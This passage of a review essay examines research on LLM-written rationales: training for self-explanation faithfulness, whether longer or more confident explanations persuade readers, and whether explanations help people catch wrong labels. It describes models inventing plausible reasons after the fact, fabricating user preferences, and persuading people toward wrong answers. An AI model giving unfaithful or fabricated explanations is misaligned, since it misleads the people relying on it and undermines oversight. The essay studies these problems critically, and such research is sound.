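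The evidence also has to rule out a system that predicts the choice first and then invents a plausible explanation for it. This is a realistic worry for classification too, because the models in Zuo and colleagues' study readily explained labels that the experts had rejected.

One objection is that people's accounts of their own decisions are also unreliable. The paper responds that psychologists treat those accounts as data that need checking too. A stronger objection is that accurate prediction and a plausible reason are enough for many practical purposes. That may be true, but they don't show why the person made the decision.

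By this standard, a model that matches annotators' labels and highlights has predicted their decisions and produced plausible reasons for them, but it hasn't yet explained why they chose those labels. The paper treats faithfulness to the model's own computation as a separate question, but there too, the rationale has to pass a test that a plausible invention would fail. Mayne and colleagues ran one such test by swapping self-explanations with other models' explanations, and the self-explanations passed by a small margin.

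### Can training make self-explanations more faithful?

One response to these doubts is to train models to give more faithful explanations, using the models' own behaviour as the standard instead of human rationales.

Doi and colleagues did this for the sentiment of tweets, sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, and news topics. They masked each word of a text in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the label's probability most, then trained two Llama-2-based models to name that word. The flip rate for the named word rose in five of six combinations of model and task. For the smaller model, it rose from 12% to 30% on tweets and from 20% to 46% on sentence pairs, but fell from 25% to 20% on news topics. Training on correct labels instead left flip rates about the same or lowered them.

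A flip rate of 30% is close to the maximum here, because a single word rarely decides the label. In a sample of tweets, masking the most influential word flipped only 34% of the smaller model's labels.

This result is weaker than it looks because the training and the test use nearly the same measure, so the models learned to name exactly the words that score well. Still, some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. After training on tweets, the larger model's flip rate rose by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics. For news, it named words like "Iraq" and "Google" rather than the emotional words it had learned to name for tweets. It also got better at rewriting a tweet to change the label it would give, which it hadn't practised. This suggests the model learned more than a fixed list of words, though the gains on new tasks were small.

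In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations by inserting either a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and checking whether the model's answer changed. During training, they rewarded the model if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. The scores below are correlations between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

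| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before → after | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, hints | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Before training, the models' explanations gave almost no indication of whether a hint had influenced them. Training clearly helped, and the improvement carried over to new datasets for hints but not for random words.

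There was also little sign that learning to disclose one kind of influence helps with another. The paper's text reports a score of 0.178 for Llama trained on random words and tested on hints, but its table gives that score for Llama trained on hints and tested on random words. For the case in the text, the table gives 0.057, barely above the untrained model's 0.038.

Cheah and colleagues used the models' answers before training to determine which insertions mattered, and did not update these records as the models changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the trained models' answers shifting to fit the old records.

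Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A short explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant, but Cheah and colleagues warn that it may leave out context people need to check the answer. They did not ask anyone how plausible the explanations were, so it isn't known whether the more faithful ones were also less convincing.

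## Do longer rationales look more convincing?

Shorter explanations, like those from Cheah and colleagues' trained models, may be less convincing. People tend to rate longer explanations as more persuasive and to have more confidence in the answers they accompany. But longer explanations usually contain more reasons, more information or arguments against the other answers, and researchers so far haven't separated the effects of these from the effect of length itself.

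### Less concise but more persuasive

The closest comparison for a classification task is a small rating exercise in *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The system in that paper labels rumours on social media as true, false or unverified, partly by classifying each reply as supporting, denying or questioning the rumour. ChatGPT then explains these labels. Human experts also wrote explanations for 10 rumours, and six annotators rated both kinds on five-point scales.

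| Quality | ChatGPT's explanations | Experts' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 3.76 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.35 | 4.36 |
| Soundness | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Informativeness | 4.13 | 3.81 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.12 | 3.67 |

ChatGPT's explanations were less concise and more persuasive than the experts', but annotators judged the reasoning in them to be hardly any sounder. The difference in persuasiveness therefore isn't explained by how good the annotators thought the reasoning was.

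This is only an association, because nobody shortened ChatGPT's explanations or lengthened the experts' to see whether the ratings would change. ChatGPT's explanations were also more informative, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this made them more persuasive. Conciseness is a rating, and the paper gives no word counts. With only two groups of explanations, anything that ChatGPT does more than the experts will seem to correlate with persuasiveness. It would be more useful to know whether annotators preferred ChatGPT's longer explanations to its shorter ones.

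A fluent explanation can also support the wrong label. For a false rumour about the last distress call from a crashed airliner, ChatGPT's explanation described two people who were looking for evidence as supporting the rumour. The system then labelled the rumour as true.

### What do persuasive rationales have in common?

*Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models two arguments on the same side of a controversial topic. Each model chose the stronger argument and wrote a rationale for its choice. The researchers measured several properties of the same rationales to compare how much each property mattered.

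In one example, both arguments oppose mandatory flu vaccination. The first is that the state shouldn't interfere with people's bodies, and the second is that forcing people to get vaccinated could make them distrust medicine. A rationale that only called the first argument "more convincing" or just repeated it would fail the study's basic quality check. A valid rationale explained that bodily autonomy is a clear ethical principle, which may persuade people more than a warning about consequences.

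The researchers started with 400 pairs of arguments and kept the 30 for which all nine models chose the argument that people had preferred, so each comparison was between rationales for the same decision. Removing rationales that failed the quality check left 204 pairs of rationales. Three crowdworkers voted on each pair and could call the two rationales equally persuasive.

Each rationale then got a score:

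score = number of wins + 0.5 × number of ties

A rationale that beats three others, ties with two and loses to one scores 4. The researchers used these scores to rank the models for each pair of arguments, then averaged the ranks. A higher rank means more persuasive rationales. They also had GPT-4 judge the same pairs of rationales.

| Model | Average rank, judged by people | Average rank, judged by GPT-4 |
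|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 7.00 | 6.18 |
| GPT-4 | 5.72 | 5.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.18 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.36 | 3.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.63 | 4.18 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3.14 | 3.42 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 2.28 | 2.14 |

The table leaves out two Llama 2 models without instruction training, which consistently failed the quality check. The average ranks are hard to interpret. According to the paper, ranks run from 1 to the number of models compared, which is seven here. But Llama-2-70B-chat's average of 7.00 has a standard deviation of 1.09, which is impossible if 7 is the highest rank. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the differences between their average ranks.

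GPT-4 ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, swapping only two neighbouring pairs. It ranked its own rationales below GPT-3.5's, so it showed no obvious bias towards its own. It judged every pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers counted a changed verdict as a tie. They then used GPT-4 for larger sets of 1,080 and 5,184 comparisons, and Llama-2-70B-chat came first in both. Any preference GPT-4 has for long texts would affect these rankings too.

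Models that were better at picking the argument people preferred did not write significantly more persuasive rationales. On the larger dataset, the two GPT models were worse at this than the Vicuna models, but their rationales were more persuasive.

To find out what made rationales persuasive, Elaraby and colleagues had crowdworkers mark two properties, contrast and novelty. Contrast means that the rationale points out weaknesses in the rejected argument. Novelty means that it adds information or a perspective found in neither argument. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a rationale's rank from its contrast, novelty and word count. They used the SHAP method to estimate how much each contributed to the predictions. Contrast contributed most, followed by length and then novelty.

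Criticising the rejected argument takes extra words, so contrast might make rationales more persuasive only by making them longer. To check this, the researchers divided the rationales into a more persuasive and a less persuasive group and compared only those whose lengths were within 20% of each other. Contrast and novelty were both significantly more common in the more persuasive group before this restriction, but only contrast still was after it.

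Contrast therefore seems to persuade people for reasons other than length. Novelty may have looked important because long rationales have more room for new information. However, any real effect of novelty would also be harder to detect, because the workers agreed much less about what counted as novel (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, against 0.82 for contrast) and the restricted set contained fewer rationales.

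Because this check holds length constant, it can show which other features matter but not whether length matters independently of content. The only evidence on length comes from the random forest, whose results could also reflect longer rationales being better in ways nobody recorded. The same problem affects contrast. Llama-2-70B-chat and GPT-4 usually criticised the rejected argument and most other models didn't, so the apparent effect of contrast may partly reflect other strengths of these two models.

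Crowdworkers may also have learned from their preparation that the more detailed rationale was the right choice. The researchers tried out their instructions on ten pairs of rationales, including five that differed a lot in form, such as length and detail, to make sure that workers followed the guidelines. Workers agreed perfectly on these five pairs but only moderately on the other five, which were similar in length (an alpha of 0.55, compared with 0.56 in the main study).

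### What do the extra sentences contain?

Elaraby and colleagues then tried to make a weak model more persuasive. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat to write two sentences in favour of the argument it chose and two against the other. This raised its average rank, as judged by GPT-4, from 4.31 to 6.65. When they instead asked it to check whether its rationale was persuasive and improve it if necessary, the rank rose only to 5.15. The four-sentence prompt made the rationales both longer and more contrastive, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

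In one of the paper's examples, the model chose between two arguments on whether to promote self-driving cars. Argument 1 is that research on them will lead to breakthroughs that are useful in other fields. Argument 2 is that they will be safer and that relatively few people will lose their jobs. The model chose argument 1 with both prompts, but its rationale grew from 42 words to 76 with the new one.

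The longer rationale dismisses argument 2 for mentioning "potential job losses", although the argument's point is that few jobs would be lost. It then lists safety as another reason to choose argument 1, even though safety is the main point of argument 2. A reader who skims the rationale will see a criticism and two supporting reasons, but only the breakthroughs support the choice.

### What happens when researchers change the length?

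The best evidence on length comes from an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024). In the experiment, 179 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two groups of 60 read answers to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, one group from GPT-3.5 and the other from Google's PaLM 2. The remaining 59 people read GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions.

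Every answer had nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). Each person saw only one version of an answer. The prompt for the short versions told the model to use as few words as possible, and the prompt for the long ones set no limit. Versions of the third length gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

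| Version | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation | 115 words | 64 words | 95 words |
| Short explanation | 34 words | 24 words | 24 words |
| No explanation | About 9 words | About 9 words | About 9 words |

These are median lengths. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data are 25 times more likely if the two lengths differ in their effect than if they don't. The Bayes factor for short explanations versus none was above 100. Stated confidence also had a clear effect, with Bayes factors above 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, though, not the size of the effect.

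The long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, reached an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Long explanations therefore made people more confident in both right and wrong answers. These results don't show whether this leads to worse decisions.

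The experiment changed more than the number of words. In one of the paper's physics questions, for example, a moving cart hits another cart and sticks to it, and the question is what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. The correct answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation is that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false; momentum is conserved. The long explanation is that the carts move at the same velocity because they stick together. It also rules out two of the other options, because the carts' different masses give them different kinetic energies and momenta.

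A reader who trusts the long version more is responding to a better explanation, which also has what Elaraby and colleagues call contrast; the short version lacks it. But longer explanations didn't make people better at recognising correct answers, as they should have if they were generally better in ways that indicated a correct answer. Models can presumably rule out the other options just as fluently when their own answer is wrong.

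The results may not fully apply to text classification. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the academic questions themselves, so they had to rely mostly on the explanation. Someone judging whether a film review is positive can read the review, so the explanation's length probably has less effect. Length may matter more for labels that depend on expert knowledge or on long documents that readers won't check.

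### Evidence from newer studies

All three models in that experiment are old. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026, but two newer studies have looked at related questions.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied how much information an AI response contained. Their 304 participants said whether they thought factual claims were true and whether they agreed with opinions, before and after reading a response. The less detailed responses had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic. The more detailed ones had at least two of each. The researchers also varied the tone, from hedged ("It is not clear") through neutral to very assertive ("Undoubtedly").

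Extra detail multiplied people's odds of switching sides by about 2.4 and moved their beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper gives an average movement of 11.6 points for both levels of detail, but this must be a misprint, because its other averages imply that one of the two should be about 14.7. Extra detail had a larger effect on people who were initially unsure.

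Judging claims as true or false is close to classification, which makes this study more relevant than most. However, it tests the effect of real additional evidence, not length. A careful reader should be more willing to believe a claim with two sources than with one. The AI's answers to the factual questions were also always correct, so the study doesn't show whether more detail makes wrong answers more persuasive.

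In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied film recommendation explanations from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They had 216 people rate a sample of 100 explanations on six statements, such as whether the explanation convinced them to watch the film.

Longer explanations got higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Explanations that were harder to read also got higher ratings (a correlation of −0.31 with a standard reading-ease score). For ratings by language models, both correlations were stronger, at 0.51 and −0.53.

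Part of the correlation with length probably comes from a single group of explanations. The researchers used five prompts, and one produced much shorter explanations, averaging about 28 words. These had an average rating of 3.12 out of 5, while the other four groups averaged between 3.49 and 3.63. The short explanations also differed in content, because the model had information only about how the recommender had connected the film to one the user had watched.

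The best-rated explanations show that true information isn't necessary for high ratings. Their prompt didn't include the user's tastes or how the recommender had chosen the film, so the model made up the user's preferences. People still rated these explanations higher than the short ones, which used the recommender's actual reason. Participants couldn't check how the recommender worked, much as readers usually can't check how a model reached its label.

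### When do longer explanations not persuade?

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, measured what people chose as well as how they rated explanations. In their two experiments, 529 people chose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their preferences. Some options were more sustainable than others, and the explanations either omitted sustainability or presented it in one of three ways.

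| Explanation | Average length | Sustainable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's preferences | 34.1 words | About chance |
| Also mentions sustainability plainly | 29.0 words | About chance |
| Also describes a benefit, such as less landfill waste | 37.2 words | 69% |
| Also mentions that other customers chose it for this reason | 36.7 words | 67% |

The two explanations that worked were the longest, so the researchers tested whether length could be the cause. Among people who read about sustainability, they checked whether someone was more likely to choose a sustainable option when its explanation was longer than those of the alternatives. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.84. The interval includes 1, which would mean that length made no difference, so the effect was not significant.

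However, the interval for the effect of length runs from a 16% reduction in the odds of a sustainable choice to an 84% increase, so the study can't rule out a substantial effect. The explanations were also similar in length, at about two sentences each, whereas the long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had roughly three to four times as many words as the short ones.

There is better evidence that length wasn't the main cause in this study. If chance is 50%, a rise to 69% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.2, above the top of the interval for length. Explanations that didn't mention sustainability were also about five words longer than those that mentioned it plainly, but neither kind affected choices.

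Halimeh and colleagues argue against adjusting their main results for length. Describing a benefit takes more words than naming a certificate, so removing the effect of length would also remove part of what they were testing. This is a good argument if the question is whether describing a benefit works. But length and content are also linked in the studies that favour longer explanations, so those studies may only show that explanations with more content are more persuasive.

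The experiment also shows why ratings are not enough. People rated how well the explanations conveyed sustainability on a seven-point scale that included a question about how convincing they were. A plain mention of sustainability raised these ratings by 1.2 points but left people's choices essentially unchanged.

Two results from earlier sections also suggest that longer rationales are not always more convincing. In Huang and colleagues' study, the annotators' blunt statements swayed readers more than ChatGPT's full explanations, and Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters often thought the thorough ECQA explanations contained too much information.

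### Why might extra words persuade people?

In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo tested whether people who don't care much about an issue use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging it. Students read a proposal to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some were told that it might start the next year, when it could affect them, and others that it might start in ten years. They then read either three or nine arguments for the exam, all strong or all weak.

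The number of arguments mattered more to students whom the exam wouldn't affect, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to students it might affect. In a pilot study, adding three weak arguments to three strong ones made the case more persuasive to uninvolved students but not to involved students.

If this applies to rationales, length should matter most to readers who have little reason to check the label, such as crowdworkers rating dozens of explanations. A moderator who has to answer for a decision might pay more attention to whether the reasons are good. Crowdworkers' ratings would then overstate how much length persuades people in practice. But nobody has tested this for rationales, and a moderator with thousands of posts to get through may also take shortcuts.

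Even an empty reason may persuade people. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the request was bigger, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), while the real one raised agreement to 42%.

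Only about 15 people received each version of the small request, and doing someone a favour isn't the same as believing a label. Still, crowdworkers also preferred GPT-3's nearly empty explanation about applying for a job. The effect of empty reasons could also partly explain why Steyvers and colleagues' participants were more confident with a short explanation than with none.

Readers may instead be responding to real information. This would be a sensible way to read, and it fits Wu and colleagues' results. It fits less well with the findings that people rated explanations with made-up preferences highly and failed to recognise correct answers when the explanations were longer. Readers may well look for information but be unable to tell whether it is true or relevant.

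Longer explanations may sound more confident. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while chatting with a persuader who argued for one of two possible answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid more for succeeding. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote 14.

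The researchers estimated how much of Claude's 7.6-percentage-point advantage could be due to particular features of its writing. For each feature, they multiplied how much more Claude used it by how much it was associated with quiz takers following the advice. They looked at word count, emotional tone, hedges such as "maybe", and two kinds of emphatic words. One kind was maximizers, words such as "completely" and "totally" that express an extreme.

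| Feature | Points explained, considered alone (95% interval) | Points explained, with all five features (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 6.5 (−0.02 to 12.2) | 4.8 (−1.4 to 10.9) |
| Maximizers | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.7) |

With all five features in the model, only maximizers had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may be related to its extremely confident claims. But the estimate for word count is more than three times as large as the one for maximizers. It is also much less certain, probably because Claude wrote about five times as much as people did, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between Claude and people. The analysis supports an effect of confident wording but doesn't rule out an effect of length.

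Length and maximizers don't guarantee persuasiveness. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 averaged 51 words per question and used more maximizers than Claude, but overall it was not significantly more persuasive than people were on the same types of question.

Other findings on tone suggest that hedging makes an answer less persuasive, but they leave open whether strong emphasis is better than a plain statement. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more with each step up in stated confidence. In Wu and colleagues' study, a neutral tone moved people's beliefs most, by 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for a very assertive tone and 10.6 for a hedged one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Steyvers and colleagues' middle level, "I am somewhat sure", is itself a hedge.

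Difficult language might work like confident language. Claude's messages contained longer sentences and harder words than people's, and Liu and colleagues suggest this style may make the writer seem more expert. That would also explain why people gave higher ratings to film recommendations that were harder to read.

### How could an experiment separate these causes?

An experiment would have to change the number of words while keeping the reasons fixed, and vice versa. The table shows how this might work for the invented film review from earlier: "The plot is thin and jokes rarely land, but the two leads are so charming that I never really minded." The explanations are also invented.

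| Version | Explanation of the label "positive" | Words |
|---|---|---|
| One reason | The review is positive because the writer finds the two leads charming. | 12 |
| Same reason, padded | When we look at what the writer says here, the review is positive, and the reason for this is that the writer finds the two leads in the film charming. | 30 |
| Empty reason added | The review is positive because the writer finds the two leads charming. It is also positive because the writer has described what they thought of the film and its leads. | 30 |
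| Real reason added | The review is positive because the writer finds the two leads charming. The writer also never really minded the film's faults, which suggests that they enjoyed watching it despite them. | 30 |
| Contrast added | The review is positive because the writer finds the two leads charming. It isn't negative, because the thin plot and weak jokes are faults that the writer says barely mattered. | 30 |
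| Confident wording | The review is definitely positive because the writer clearly finds the two leads charming. | 14 |

Readers would estimate the probability that the label is right, first without an explanation and then with one of the six versions. If the padded version raised their estimates more than the 12-word version, length alone would be persuasive. If padding had no effect but the empty reason raised estimates, readers would be responding to the number of apparent reasons. If only the real reason and the contrast raised estimates, readers would be responding to the content. Comparing the two short versions would show the effect of tone.

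Paying some readers for accurate estimates would test Petty and Cacioppo's explanation, since padding and empty reasons should have less effect on those readers if it is right. The experiment should also include wrong labels, because a real reason for a wrong label may persuade people just as well.

A model told to pad a rationale will often add new reasons, so people who don't know the study's purpose should list the reasons in each version. Clumsy padding could also annoy readers and hide an effect of length. To check for this, the researchers could ask other people how natural each version sounds.

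The same material could show whether length affects agreement and persuasiveness in opposite directions. Suppose a person had written the 12-word explanation. The padded version gives the same reason and contains 11 of those 12 words, but its single-word F1 against the person's explanation is only 0.52. If readers found the padded version more convincing, its 18 extra words would have increased its persuasiveness while nearly halving its measured agreement.

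## Do convincing rationales help people spot wrong labels?

Convincing rationales usually don't help people spot wrong labels. In most experiments, explanations make people accept more of a model's answers, including wrong ones. The clearest exception comes from logic questions, where people could compare the explanation with the short text it was about.

### Reliance, accuracy and discrimination

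Suppose a reader checks 100 labels from a model, 50 right and 50 wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. Reliance is the share of labels the reader accepts. Accuracy is the share the reader correctly accepts or rejects. Discrimination is how well the reader tells right labels from wrong ones. A simple measure is the acceptance rate for right labels minus the rate for wrong ones. The numbers below are invented.

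| | No rationale | Persuasive rationale | Useful rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Reliance | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points | 50 points |

With the persuasive rationale, the reader accepts five more correct labels and five more wrong ones. Reliance rises by ten points, but accuracy and discrimination stay the same. The useful rationale improves both without changing reliance.

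Accuracy can mislead when the model is mostly right. If 80 of the 100 labels were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the persuasive rationale would raise the reader's accuracy from 68% to 74%. This gain would come from accepting more labels, not from getting better at spotting errors. A study therefore has to report results for right and wrong labels separately, as Steyvers and colleagues did when they found that long explanations raised people's confidence in both.

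### A test with persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this question on a classification task. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and chose one of two labels. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year.

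Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The prompts for these explanations specified no style (neutral), a persuasive style, or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" (extreme). For a 28-year-old manager, the neutral explanation listed her job, degree and capital gains. The extreme one described her as "a beacon of success and prosperity".

The three kinds of explanation were similar in average length, so the experiment mostly compares styles. But individual explanations could still differ a lot in length, as with one student whose neutral explanation has about 190 words and mildly persuasive one about 120.

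GPT-4o was right about 67% to 69% of the time on students and 72% to 76% on incomes. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), and only the neutral explanation significantly increased reliance compared with showing the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive explanation nearly did, and the extreme one had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The researchers had predicted that reliance would rise with persuasiveness and that persuasive explanations would lower accuracy.

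Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, though this analysis was exploratory and the paper gives no significance test for it. If reliance rose by five points on both, accuracy with a model that is right 70% of the time would rise by only two points, a change probably too small to detect in this study. So the unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out a small benefit from following the model more often, but there is no sign that explanations made people better at spotting its mistakes.

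Two other exploratory results count against the persuasive styles. About 30% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, though this difference was not significant. People also took longest to decide after the extreme explanations, even though timing began only once the whole explanation had appeared.

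Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences between the three styles, but they did not test these explanations on people.

### Do arguments on both sides help?

A one-sided explanation gives the reader no reason to reject the label. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether adding a case against the answer would help people spot wrong answers. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

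Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), and a summary of that trace. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and discrimination is calculated from the two columns before it.

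| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
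| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |

In the paper's figures, every kind of explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and reasoning traces helped as much as two-sided explanations did. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations help. The paper also concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust, but false trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

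A footnote attributes the high false trust among people who saw no explanation to their limited knowledge of the subjects. That may well be the reason, but it doesn't change the comparison. People who saw only the answer were close to guessing, and any explanation gave them some information to judge it by.

Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided explanations and fell to 46.9% with two-sided ones. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of four and seven points could easily be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance tests for them.

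Two-sided explanations could also be twice as long, because the prompt allowed 250 words for the answer and another 250 against it, while one-sided explanations were limited to 250 in total. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the opposing argument from the effect of length. The opposing argument also isn't always strong. In the paper's example, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes that someone might make in the calculation.

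People didn't always judge answers more accurately when they found an explanation helpful. They said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces did. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. For two-sided explanations, accuracy was instead higher when people found them helpful (64%) than when they didn't (51%).

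### What if readers already know the answer?

*Arguments that Alter Minds* tested arguments on questions that most people can answer from common sense. The questions came from Social IQA, which covers social situations, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday general knowledge. The researchers had GPT-4o argue for and against 200 answers, half of them right and half wrong. They then collected 3,000 ratings on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

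| Argument shown | Social IQA: right / wrong answers | Gap | CommonsenseQA: right / wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 / 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 / 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 / 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 / 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 / 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 / 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 / 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 / 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more likely, as expected, but they also made right answers seem less likely. In one question, a teacher plays the piano and explains a song to her students, and the right answer is that they are in a music room. Ratings of this answer fell by a point after GPT-4o argued for it. The researchers suggest that calling an obvious answer "plausible" implies that it is only plausible.

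Seeing both sides didn't restore people's judgement, mainly because the opposing arguments lowered their ratings of right answers. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the raters could explain part of the change. Those differences can't explain why opposing arguments lowered ratings of right answers much more than supporting arguments did, because the ratings with each kind of argument came from a single study.

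An argument's length had almost no relation to how much it changed the ratings. But the prompt limited every argument to two sentences, so this result provides little evidence about the much longer explanations in other studies.

The effect of two-sided arguments may depend on what readers already know. People know where music lessons take place, so a clever argument is more likely to confuse than inform them. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people how well they knew each problem. Those who thought they could solve it with more time judged 64.0% of the answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with none. Those who said they knew the answer did better with no explanation (80.0%) than with a two-sided one (61.5%). These subgroups must be small, since each condition had about 200 judgements.

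### Explanations or sources?

A system can show readers where to check the answer instead of adding arguments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. They created its responses with ChatGPT and took the source links from the search engine Perplexity. The last column is the average for right and wrong answers.

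| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

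Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the system was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the difference may be partly because careful people click more.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The difference may partly reflect the questions themselves, since only three had self-contradictory explanations.

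In fact-checking, the label depends on the source evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a model's true-or-false verdicts on claims, with two evidence documents one click away. For each claim, people decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. In every condition, they named the evidence as the most useful information, but they used it less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when an explanation seemed weak, so the risk is greatest when a wrong explanation is convincing enough that nobody checks the evidence.

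### When explanations did help

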